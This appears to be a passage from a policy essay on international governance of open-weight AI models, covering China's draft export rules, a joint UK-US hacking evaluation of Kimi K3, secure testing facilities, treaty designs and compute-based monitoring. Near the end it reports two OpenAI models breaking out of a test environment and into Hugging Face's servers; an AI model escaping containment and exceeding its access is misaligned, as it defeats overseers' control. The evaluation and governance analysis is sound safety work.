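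Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the restricted group would include models with 2 trillion weights or more, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account run by the state broadcaster, adds two other criteria, which are more than 10²⁶ training operations and abilities among the top ten in the world. Of the nine leading Chinese open-weight models of late 2026, only Kimi K3.1 Pro meets the size criterion, but the ability criterion could cover several more.

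These limits restrict open releases much less than they appear to. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) notes that the controls would not apply to models that developers have already published, and that future open releases would get automatic licences. According to Xinhua, the commerce ministry's spokesperson described this as approval practically on filing. So the draft resembles Chen's tiers, but it leaves out the security assessment for open frontier models, the part most likely to catch a dangerous release.

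These rules create odd incentives. If Moonshot wanted to install a restricted model privately on a German bank's servers, it would need an export licence. If it published the same weights for everyone, it would get the licence automatically, and the bank could download them. Selling the bank access through an API would need no licence at all. This makes sense if Beijing mainly wants to track commercial transfers, but it makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse, although the ministry gave that as one of its reasons.

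It is harder to predict how the draft would treat hacking. It would restrict technology for finding software flaws and prohibit technology for generating malicious code, but a strong general model can do both. If officials treated such a model as a malicious-code technology, its developer could not export it, even with the automatic licence. If they applied the prohibition only to specialised tools, a developer could release a model like GLM-5.3 almost freely. Their interpretation could determine whether the next Chinese model with strong hacking skills becomes public.

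Developers already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries settle the final rules. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) explains that developers decide for themselves whether a model is on the list, and report the recipient, the country and the intended use. A public download has no single recipient or use, so registration can give officials little information about where the weights will end up. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases, according to 玉渊谭天. The process therefore delayed those two by a few days at most.

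Even so, the government now has a list it can add to and a licence it could stop granting automatically. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could close off the supply later. Webster thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to prompt this, because the state already monitors the platforms they would have to organise on. He finds a cyber threat to China's own interests more plausible. An engineer at Z.ai told the Jamestown Foundation that publication changes little, because most people lack the compute to run the largest models on a threatening scale and the United States has better ones. This argument is reassuring about rival states but not about ransomware gangs, which need to rent only enough chips to run a few copies.

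The spokesperson also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding countries. If China tightened the rules for other countries, it could reward its partners with access to models.

The export list does not cover foreign models entering China. A company that offers one to the Chinese public must meet China's rules for generative AI services, which include political censorship. These rules apply to the service, so they do little to restrict a model file that someone runs privately.

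### Why national rules leak

Suppose a company in Paris builds a model that can break into hospital networks without help, and the European Commission persuades it not to publish the weights. Five weeks later, a developer in a country that does not restrict such releases publishes an equally capable model, and a gang in Marseille downloads it that evening.

The only benefit of the Commission's action was to delay the gang by five weeks, which helps if hospitals use the time for repairs. The AI Act also applies to the second developer if it offers its model in Europe, but that developer may have no European staff or assets, and a fine would not remove the files from circulation. If European authorities then tell companies not to use the second model, French hospitals will probably obey and be left without a tool that the gang has.

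How long blocking a model delays attackers depends on how far it is ahead of everyone else's. Blocking the Paris model could have gained a year if it had been a year ahead, but would have gained nothing if another country had already published an equally capable one. The United States is roughly in the latter situation today. Stopping Amazon from publishing Ergo would not have protected anyone from abilities that Kimi K3.1 Pro already offered, whereas a Chinese rule that held back the strongest Chinese model could delay attackers everywhere.

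The US government has even fewer ways than the EU to act on a foreign model. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. The Jamestown Foundation finds that no legal tool for controlling weights has replaced it. Chinese legal scholars have noted that uploading a model to Hugging Face puts it beyond US export control.

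MacCarthy thinks fewer people would get around a US ban than critics claim. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and a ban could cover both. He compares such a ban to laws against guns and child pornography, which reduce harm although some people break them. The size of the best models partly supports his argument, because running one takes about twenty high-end chips, and a group that cannot afford them has to rent them from someone.

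But unlike a gun, which has to be physically carried across the border, a model can be downloaded from any server in the world, and users can rent chips from foreign cloud companies. The comparison also works best for harms that grow with the number of offenders. If a ban stopped 90 of 100 people who wanted to use a model for fraud, it would prevent most of the fraud. If the same 100 people wanted to start a pandemic, ten would still have the model, and one of them might be enough to cause it.

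MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach developers, servers and users abroad, so he proposes cooperation, above all with China. He suggests that the United States make safety testing a condition of access to its market for every model, open or closed, which would also give it bargaining power. The exclusion removes that bargaining power. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI, where they could discuss this, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In the example, a shared limit would have to bind the second developer before 5 April, and both governments would need to trust the test that showed its model was over the limit.

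## How international evaluation could work

Britain and the United States already test Chinese models together. In July 2026, their government testing centers, AISI and CAISI, measured how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could hack. Moonshot had opened the model to customers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The centers reported their results on 23 July, which left Moonshot up to four days to reconsider, but neither government had the authority to make it wait.

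### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two centers used a public test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, and a private one, AISI's The Last Ones. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. It records how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack, from crashing the browser to running any code on the victim's machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the average score of American models on ExploitBench. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with 32 steps.

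| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model but far behind the two strongest closed models. It got through the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while they did so in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to establish how dangerous Kimi K3 is, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

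The centers called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their usual hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' service safeguards to measure full ability, so ordinary customers of those models would get much less help. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

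Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, outsiders could test the model without the company's cooperation. AISI had planned to wait until it could download the weights before running its own short hacking tasks on the model. But after publication, a bad result can only warn defenders. The July test came earlier because Moonshot sold access to the model before publishing the weights. If a developer started selling access and published the weights on the same day, outsiders would have no time to test the model beforehand.

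### The network of government institutes

AISI and CAISI belong to a group with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and that Britain would coordinate the group.

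China and the United Arab Emirates are not members. Of the 14 leading developers of open-weight models, only four (Amazon, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Mistral) are based in a member country.

The network finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. It recommends that they decide what to measure before choosing a test, check automatic grades against human ones, and record every change they make to improve a model's answers.

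The guidance is useful but basic. It does not cover tests of safeguards, of a model's tendencies, of long tasks done with tools, or of how much a model helps people compared with a web search. These tests matter most before an open release, and the guidance would not cover The Last Ones itself. The members plan to write about agents next.

The network has no power over any developer. CAISI (2026) has said it will use the discussions to advocate for American interests, and other members presumably do the same for theirs. Governments can use the network to agree on methods, but it is therefore far from an independent examiner.

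### Which models to test, and who tests them

An international regime could not test every model on Hugging Face, so it needs a way to select a few. Most proposals select them by training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and lists suggested thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold range. Compute is a convenient measure because inspectors can count chips and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

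Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations to train today would need about 10²⁴ in two years and would fall below a threshold set between the two. Some proposals therefore call for reviewing the threshold every year, and others every couple of months.

Open weights create a further gap in rules based on training compute. A company could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it on hacking for a tiny fraction of what Moonshot spent. A rule that counted only the new training would not cover the resulting model, so it should also count the compute used to train the original. That would still leave out small specialised models, such as those for protein design. A sensible rule would use compute as a first filter and also cover any model that does well on a short test of dangerous skills, whatever its size.

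The choice of tester is more political. A developer knows its model best but wants to release it. Its home government may want the same thing if the country is proud of the company, while a rival government may want to hold the company back. Pairing the home institute with a foreign one chosen by lot would partly balance these biases and make it harder for either institute to hide an embarrassing result.

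### Testing weights that nobody else has

To run a model without filters and retrain it before publication, an outside tester needs some control over the weights. A test could work like this:

1. The developer computes a hash of the weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and gives it to the testers.
2. The developer loads the weights onto machines in a locked facility, with no connection to the outside except a slow line for text.
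3. The testers fine-tune the model and run their tests. They take away scores and records, and the weights stay inside.
4. Guards check that nobody removes a disk, and the facility erases its copies.
5. When the developer publishes the model, anyone can compute the hash of the download and check that it is the file the testers examined.

A slow data connection provides much of the protection against theft of a model's weights. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro fills 2.8 trillion bytes, which would take about 259 days to copy out at a million bits per second. In a three-week test, a thief using the whole connection could copy about 8% of the file. The limit would hardly affect the testers, because ten full attempts at The Last Ones produce at most a billion tokens, or roughly four billion bytes of text, which the same connection could carry in nine hours.

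The hash is less helpful if the developer changes the model after testing. Fixing a bug or compressing the model to run on smaller machines produces a new hash, even if the model behaves almost identically. The testers would then need to repeat a small set of tests, and the rules should specify in advance which changes require the full set.

Where the testing facility should be depends on whose secrets are at greater risk. A developer hosting the tests in its own data center could watch them, train its next model on the questions, or connect the testers to a weaker model. Officials could copy the weights if the tests ran in a government building. Some chips reduce both problems by keeping data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor and issuing a signed record of which model they are running. But researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken such protections,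 and a government always has physical access to machines in its own buildings. For an American test of a Chinese model, or the reverse, a facility in a third country that both sides can inspect looks safer.

Secrecy is a smaller problem for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because its developer plans to release the weights anyway. If the model passes the evaluation, the developer loses a few weeks' lead if the weights leak. But if it fails, a leak would be the release that the evaluation was supposed to prevent. The testing facility therefore has to be secure enough for a dangerous model, even though most models will turn out not to be dangerous.

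### Sharing results and delaying a release

A detailed test report could itself be dangerous, because it might describe how the testers improved the model's attacks or contain a working attack on software that people still use. In a blog post for the network, Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation but withholding material such as biological and cyber data sets and methods of getting around safeguards.

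An international regime could share different results with different groups. The public would learn whether the model crossed a red line and how many attempts the testers made. Partner institutes would also see the scores and methods. The testers would report each software flaw only to the people who maintain that software. Other governments would still learn from these results which unreleased model is worth stealing, which is another reason to guard the facility well.

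Somebody must also decide whether a bad result delays publication. If any member could demand a delay, harmless models would often get stuck. Suppose each of ten members has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If two members have to object, it falls to about 9%. A reasonable rule might let any two institutes delay a release for 60 days, after which it could go ahead unless a larger majority extended the delay. Who gets a vote, and whether poorer countries have a fair share of the votes, matters as much as the number of objections needed.

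### An invented model

Three designs from the literature combine these choices differently. Suppose a company in Canada has trained Tern, an open-weight model with 1 trillion weights, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and plans to publish it on 1 March. Governments have agreed that a model crosses a red line if it breaks into a well-defended practice network in at least two of ten attempts. With its refusals removed, Tern breaks in on four of ten attempts. No published model has ever broken in.

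| | Shared tests | Certified countries | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | Tern | Canada's regulation of AI | Tern, and the company's security and management |
| When they act | Before publication | During periodic reviews | From the training stage onwards |
| Who can stop Tern | Canada | Canada, under pressure from trading partners | The network of institutes |
| New institution | None | An international certifying body | The existing network, with legal powers |

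### Shared tests with mutual recognition

Under this design, governments agree on tests and accept each other's results. Canada's institute and a partner chosen by lot, say Japan's, test Tern in January and find that it crosses the red line. The other members accept the finding without repeating the tests. If four governments each ran their own three-week test, one after another, the company would wait twelve weeks instead of three.

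Governments already do something similar for chemicals. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed methods. Each country still makes its own decisions about the chemical. Under a similar system for Tern, every member would know about the four break-ins, but only Canada could act on them. If Canadian law gave officials no power over a release, the company could still publish on 1 March.

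A developer could seek a lenient tester by setting up an office in the member country with the weakest institute. For ordinary products, inspectors address this by rechecking a sample after sale and withdrawing recognition from careless laboratories, but that comes too late for model weights, which can't be recalled once released. Few models would be strong enough to need the test, so two institutes could examine each one before release.

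This is the easiest design to start because the network already exists and nobody has to give up authority. It would mostly help governments that want to act but lack evidence.

### Certification of whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country's rules and regulators meet a common standard. Other countries could then refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country specialised chips. The proposal draws on international regimes for aviation, shipping and money laundering. For example, an airline cannot add flights to the United States if its home country's regulator fails an American audit against international standards.

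The organization's inspectors would have visited Ottawa the year before and asked whether Canada tests models like Tern with their safeguards removed and can stop a release. They would not test Tern themselves. If Canada could do both, its regulator would block Tern in February; otherwise, Canada would risk losing its certificate, and Canadian firms that use AI could lose customers abroad. That risk would give the government a strong reason to pass a suitable law before any company trained a model like Tern.

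The design addresses a government's failure to regulate, which mutual recognition does not address. It also lets each country regulate in its own way. But the penalty works poorly for open weights, because a free download doesn't pass through customs and the company may have no sales to lose. If Canada allowed the release and lost its certificate in June, people would have been copying Tern for three months by then.

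Trade restrictions would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot see which model designed a car part, and the public learned only by accident that Cursor's flagship model was built from Moonshot's. Canada would take a threat to its trade seriously, but few countries could do without goods from China or the United States, where 12 of the 14 leading open-weight developers are based. Restricting chips is the more credible penalty, though it depends on the few countries that make the best chips.

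### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Auditors would examine the model and how its developer protects against theft and manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the treaty would cover Tern from the start. The company would declare the training run, and auditors would test the model during training. Suppose they found in November, with training three-quarters done, that Tern had broken into the practice network once in ten attempts and was improving quickly. The auditors could pause training before Tern reached the red line. To resume, the company would have to show that it could remove the hacking ability or protect the model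 well enough.

This is the only one of the three designs in which outsiders could stop Tern themselves. Pausing early also leaves less to steal. But the pause would prevent the company from finishing even a closed version, which might have helped Canadian hospitals find flaws in their own software. The institutes would also gain power over what anyone may develop, even though the danger in Tern's case comes mainly from publication. A treaty that allowed them to pause only the release of weights would deal with that danger and give them much less power, but it would not help if the company's employees or a thief misused Tern.

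The hardest question is what evidence should trigger the pause. Scholefield and colleagues describe two opposite answers. Righetti would have evaluators design tests so convincing that a bad result persuades policymakers to intervene, such as a trial of whether untrained people can make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to provide positive evidence of safety. If the institutes had evidence only from a practice network, since no real company had suffered an attack, Tern could probably be published under Righetti's approach, but it could not be published under Miotti and Wasil's.

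Requiring developers to prove safety would be far too strict for most models, because nobody can prove that a general tool is harmless. The requirement makes more sense for the few models that cross a red line and whose release cannot be undone.

### Secrets, missed abilities and outsiders

Rival governments will not show each other their best models. This is a serious problem for a regime that covers all development, and critics often treat it as fatal to any international testing. A regime limited to open releases would require much less disclosure, because testers would need access only to models that developers are about to give to everyone, rivals included. Anthropic's unreleased models and China's military systems could stay out of it. The remaining secrets are the training methods, which testers don't need, and the tests themselves.

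Dangerous abilities that evaluations miss are a harder problem. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's view that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in a prompt can greatly alter a score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. A pass should therefore permit publication, but nobody should describe the model as safe.

Having more than one institute test a model helps only if they work differently. If two institutes each overlook a dangerous model one time in five, and their errors are independent, both will overlook it one time in 25. If they use the same prompts and tools, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that both overlook it may stay close to one in five. The network's guidance handles this fairly well by recommending that evaluators grade answers the same way every time, while letting them adapt prompts and settings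 to get the best performance from each model. An international regime should standardise its grading and let institutes compete to draw out dangerous abilities.

As with the invented Paris model, withholding Tern would gain little time if a developer in a country outside the regime soon published an equally strong one. The network's current members could do little on their own, because Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models. If China joined, 13 of the 14 leading developers would be based in member countries, and the other is in the Emirates.

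A company could still move its staff and weights to a country outside the regime. It would need tens of thousands of chips there to train its next model, and members could refuse to supply them. Members would also have to notice the move, and a country that wanted to hide a training run would try to conceal the move.

### Whether China and the United States share an interest

Criminals can use a downloaded open-weight model to attack Shanghai as easily as Chicago, wherever its developer is based, and a pandemic could reach either city just as easily. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation with a participant in seven years of unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, describes shared concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for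 cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the mistrust.

Whether a shared fear leads to restraint depends on what each government gains from releasing a model. Suppose two countries each have a dangerous model they could release. A country that releases its model gets a benefit of 2, in users and prestige. If either model is released, both countries suffer a harm of 10, and releasing the second, similar model adds no further harm.

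| | China holds back | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 0, China 0 | US −10, China −8 |
| **US publishes** | US −8, China −10 | US −8, China −8 |

The United States does best to hold back if it expects China to hold back, and to publish if it expects China to publish, since it then at least gets the gain. China faces the same choice. Both would prefer joint restraint and neither would want to break it, but each needs some confidence in the other. If the gain is *b* and the harm is *c*, a government should hold back when it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is above *b*/*c*. This threshold is 20% for a gain of 2 and a harm of 10, and would rise to 80% if the gain were 8.

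Shared tests could supply that confidence, because each side would see that the other's models had been examined. They would not change the decision of a government that thought it would gain more from a release than it would lose. At present, companies decide whether to release their models. Moonshot or Amazon would receive most of the gain from a release and suffer little of the harm, so either might go ahead even if both governments preferred restraint.

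China leads in open-weight models and the United States in closed ones, so China would lose more from a limit on publishing weights and would probably want something in return. The United States could offer early warning of security weaknesses. For example, if an American company found that its new closed model could break into hospital networks, the US government could tell China what kind of weakness to repair before open models caught up. Some Americans would object to helping a rival defend itself, but many of the same weaknesses exist in American hospitals, and attackers will learn of them eventually.

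Suspicion is strong in both the US and China. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable and of using export-controlled Nvidia chips. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators say Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was pulling ahead. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials make a more self-interested case for the talks, which is that they give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That insight is a lasting reason for Washington to attend, but also a reason for Beijing to say little.

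Some shared proposals already exist outside government. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for countries to coordinate their safety tests so that others can compare and review the results. Researchers at Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the report, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. It also calls for testing for dangerous abilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It found that most of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

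### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. At their summit in Washington in late September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the two governments that match closely, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

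Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China incident channel or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit between the two leaders brought no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups it created. The channel could help after an open-weight model is released. For example, if a gang used the model to attack Chinese power stations, the U.S. government might share what it knew. But the channel gives neither government a say before the weights are public.

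The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. It adds that in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

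Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had reached an agreement on military AI, under which no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also called the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

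Exchanging best practices is a much smaller step than accepting each other's test results, and a joint power to delay a release would go further still. The American and Chinese governments could check how closely their tests agree without sharing any secrets. An institute from each country could test Kimi K3, whose weights both already have, against the same red line and then compare findings. If one found an ability that the other had missed, both would know how much more work was needed before either could rely on the other's test of an unreleased model.

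## What can be monitored across borders

An open-weight model can pass through several countries before it harms anyone, and each government sees only some of the steps. Suppose a company in South Korea trains a model called Heron and publishes it on a hosting platform in the United States. A programmer in Brazil removes its refusals, trains it further on hacking and sells the result to a gang, which uses it to attack a hospital in Poland. Heron has 500 billion weights but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, a common design that saves compute.

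### Training in South Korea

Training is the easiest stage to observe because it takes so many chips. A rule of thumb for the number of operations is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. With 40 trillion tokens, Heron takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the company needs about 3,900 of them for 90 days.

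South Korea could require the company to report a run of this size, then compare the report with the data center's electricity use or send inspectors. Other governments could track sales of advanced chips, which only a few companies make, and look for large data centers in satellite images. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that locating a data center falls far short of determining what its chips are doing. Foreign officials would probably need help from South Korea or the company to learn about Heron before its release. They could easily miss an undisclosed run in a data center that mostly does other work.

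### Compute thresholds and efficiency

Without a threshold, a reporting rule would cover even student projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed the two lowest thresholds in the table. The last column uses the same assumption about the H100 as the Heron example.

| Training operations | What happens above the threshold | H100s needed for 90 days |
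|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring, in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | Training is illegal, in the same draft | 320 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 applies; China's draft export list also uses this figure | 32,000 |

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier and some used far less compute. A rule with California's 10²⁶ threshold would therefore miss most of the year's models from one of the strongest developers. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the lower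 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he thinks it trains more efficiently.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Forum user Vladimir_Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Fable, to have used more. That reading seems fair, and even a run of 10²⁵ operations takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. The bigger worry is how quickly the number of operations is falling.

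Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a company could train a model as capable as Heron with about 1,300 chips next year and 48 in four years. Progress can also come in jumps: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of compute. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) adds that distillation can produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the usual compute.

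A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would have to monitor more and more people. By the fourth year, a threshold that still covered models as capable as Heron would also cover university laboratories and medium-sized firms, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

Another option is to measure something closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three versions of Claude Sonnet had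 nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Anthropic would instead combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and of its ability to evade monitoring.

These measurements indicate danger better than compute does, but a foreign government cannot make them without access to the model or the developer's records. Without that access, it can at least count chips from outside.

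### Publication in the United States

A government could learn of Heron earlier through a model registry, an official list in which developers record models they plan to publish. An entry might give the planned date, the training compute, the test results, any earlier model the developer built on, and a hash of the weights. If the company had to register Heron 60 days before release, testers in other countries could ask to examine it while the company could still hold it back. China and the EU already collect some of this information, through China's new export registration and the EU's notice for large models, but neither shares it with every country a release would affect.

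A registry depends on developers' honesty, and someone who plans to publish a dangerous model anonymously will not register it. A hash also matches only exact copies, so it would not identify the Brazilian programmer's modified version. Investigators can often still recognize a modified model by comparing its weights with the original's, because fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly.

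The hosting platform records which account uploaded Heron, how often people download it and which other models uploaders say they derived from it. The platform could hold an upload until somebody checked the registry, or remove a file at a government's request. Removal would deter law-abiding users, but others could get copies elsewhere, and the platform could not count those downloads.

Download counts are only a rough measure of a model's use, even while the file is still online. One company's software may download the same model a thousand times, and many people can use a copy that was downloaded once. The counts still help evaluators spot trends and decide which modified versions to test.

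### Modification in Brazil and private use

The programmer trains Heron on 300 million tokens of hacking material. By the same formula, this takes 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/130,000 as many as the original training. Sixteen H100s could do it in about four hours.

If the programmer rents the chips, the cloud company sees a customer's name, a payment and an afternoon's use of 16 chips. It would see much the same if a hospital fine-tuned Heron on its letters. The company might tell the two apart by reading the training data, but customers can encrypt their files, and few would accept routine inspection. A government that wanted to know who rented the chips would need help from the cloud company, and often from the country where the company operates.

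A company that sells hosted access to Heron can see much more, because it receives customers' prompts. Checking the prompts would catch some careless attackers, but others would move to another host or a private copy.

Private use of downloaded weights largely goes unobserved. If the gang runs Heron on its own machines, no developer, platform or government receives a record of its requests. About four large chips can hold the whole model, and a compressed version needs fewer. Police could search the machines once they had a suspect, but watching everyone's computers in advance would require surveillance that few people would tolerate. Even Scher and colleagues, who want much tighter controls than most, consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable and doubt that it is possible.

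### Harm in Poland

After the attack, the hospital knows that somebody has locked its files but may not know that an AI model helped. The South Korean company has no record of the gang's prompts, so it can't report the incident either. The Polish police might identify Heron if they seized the gang's computers and compared the weights with published models. To trace the modified version to Brazil, they would need help from the Brazilian police and probably from an American platform.

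The best-known incident so far was much easier to trace. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. OpenAI had run the test itself and disclosed what happened. Yet California's law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish blames reliance on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen the law.

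The EU's AI Act did make the same incident reportable, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, warns that the Act may not cover future ones. A better rule would require reports based on the harm caused, regardless of how much compute the model used or who trained it. For open-weight models, the duty to report would have to fall largely on victims, hosts and the firms that investigate attacks. Victims are often reluctant to admit a break-in, so they would need assurance that the authority would keep their names and unrepaired weaknesses confidential.

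Any government can download Heron and test it again after its release without anyone's cooperation. The weights stay the same, but the software that directs them improves. Suppose Heron reached step 12 of a 32-step practice attack on the day of its release, and step 25 a year later with better software. Hospitals would need a warning even though no new model had appeared.

Such tests are cheap. AISI paid $46 for a full attempt with GLM-5.2 in July. At that price, ten attempts by each of 14 leading open-weight models every three months would cost about $26,000 a year in model use. Staff would cost far more, but this still seems one of the best investments a government could make. Defenders can use a retest to learn what to repair, and testers can use it to estimate more realistically how much the next model might improve after publication.

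### The American plan of 2024

The US government once planned to monitor open-weight models in much this way. In 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights but did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks became large enough. For each risk, officials would choose early indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses if a model crossed a threshold.

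One of the main indicators was the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the capability lag from the government's point of view. NTIA treated closed models as a preview of what open-weight models could do later. It also warned against selecting models only by size or compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B had outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests, and some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of weights.

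NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. It published the plan less than six months before Trump took office. In January 2025, he revoked the Biden order that had commissioned the report, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. Some of the monitoring has happened anyway. CAISI has tested leading Chinese models, and AISI and Epoch AI have measured the lag. But the 2026 federal review reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so it does not provide the thresholds and prepared responses that were the core of the plan.

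### Six layers of verification

Monitoring becomes harder when a government has a reason to hide something. Suppose the four countries in the example agree that nobody will publish a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until outsiders have tested it. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts, divide the work of verifying such an agreement into four checks:

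- The declared models and their outputs came from the training and use that the developer described.
- The declared models have the properties that the rule requires, such as an acceptable test result.
- Known data centers did no undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

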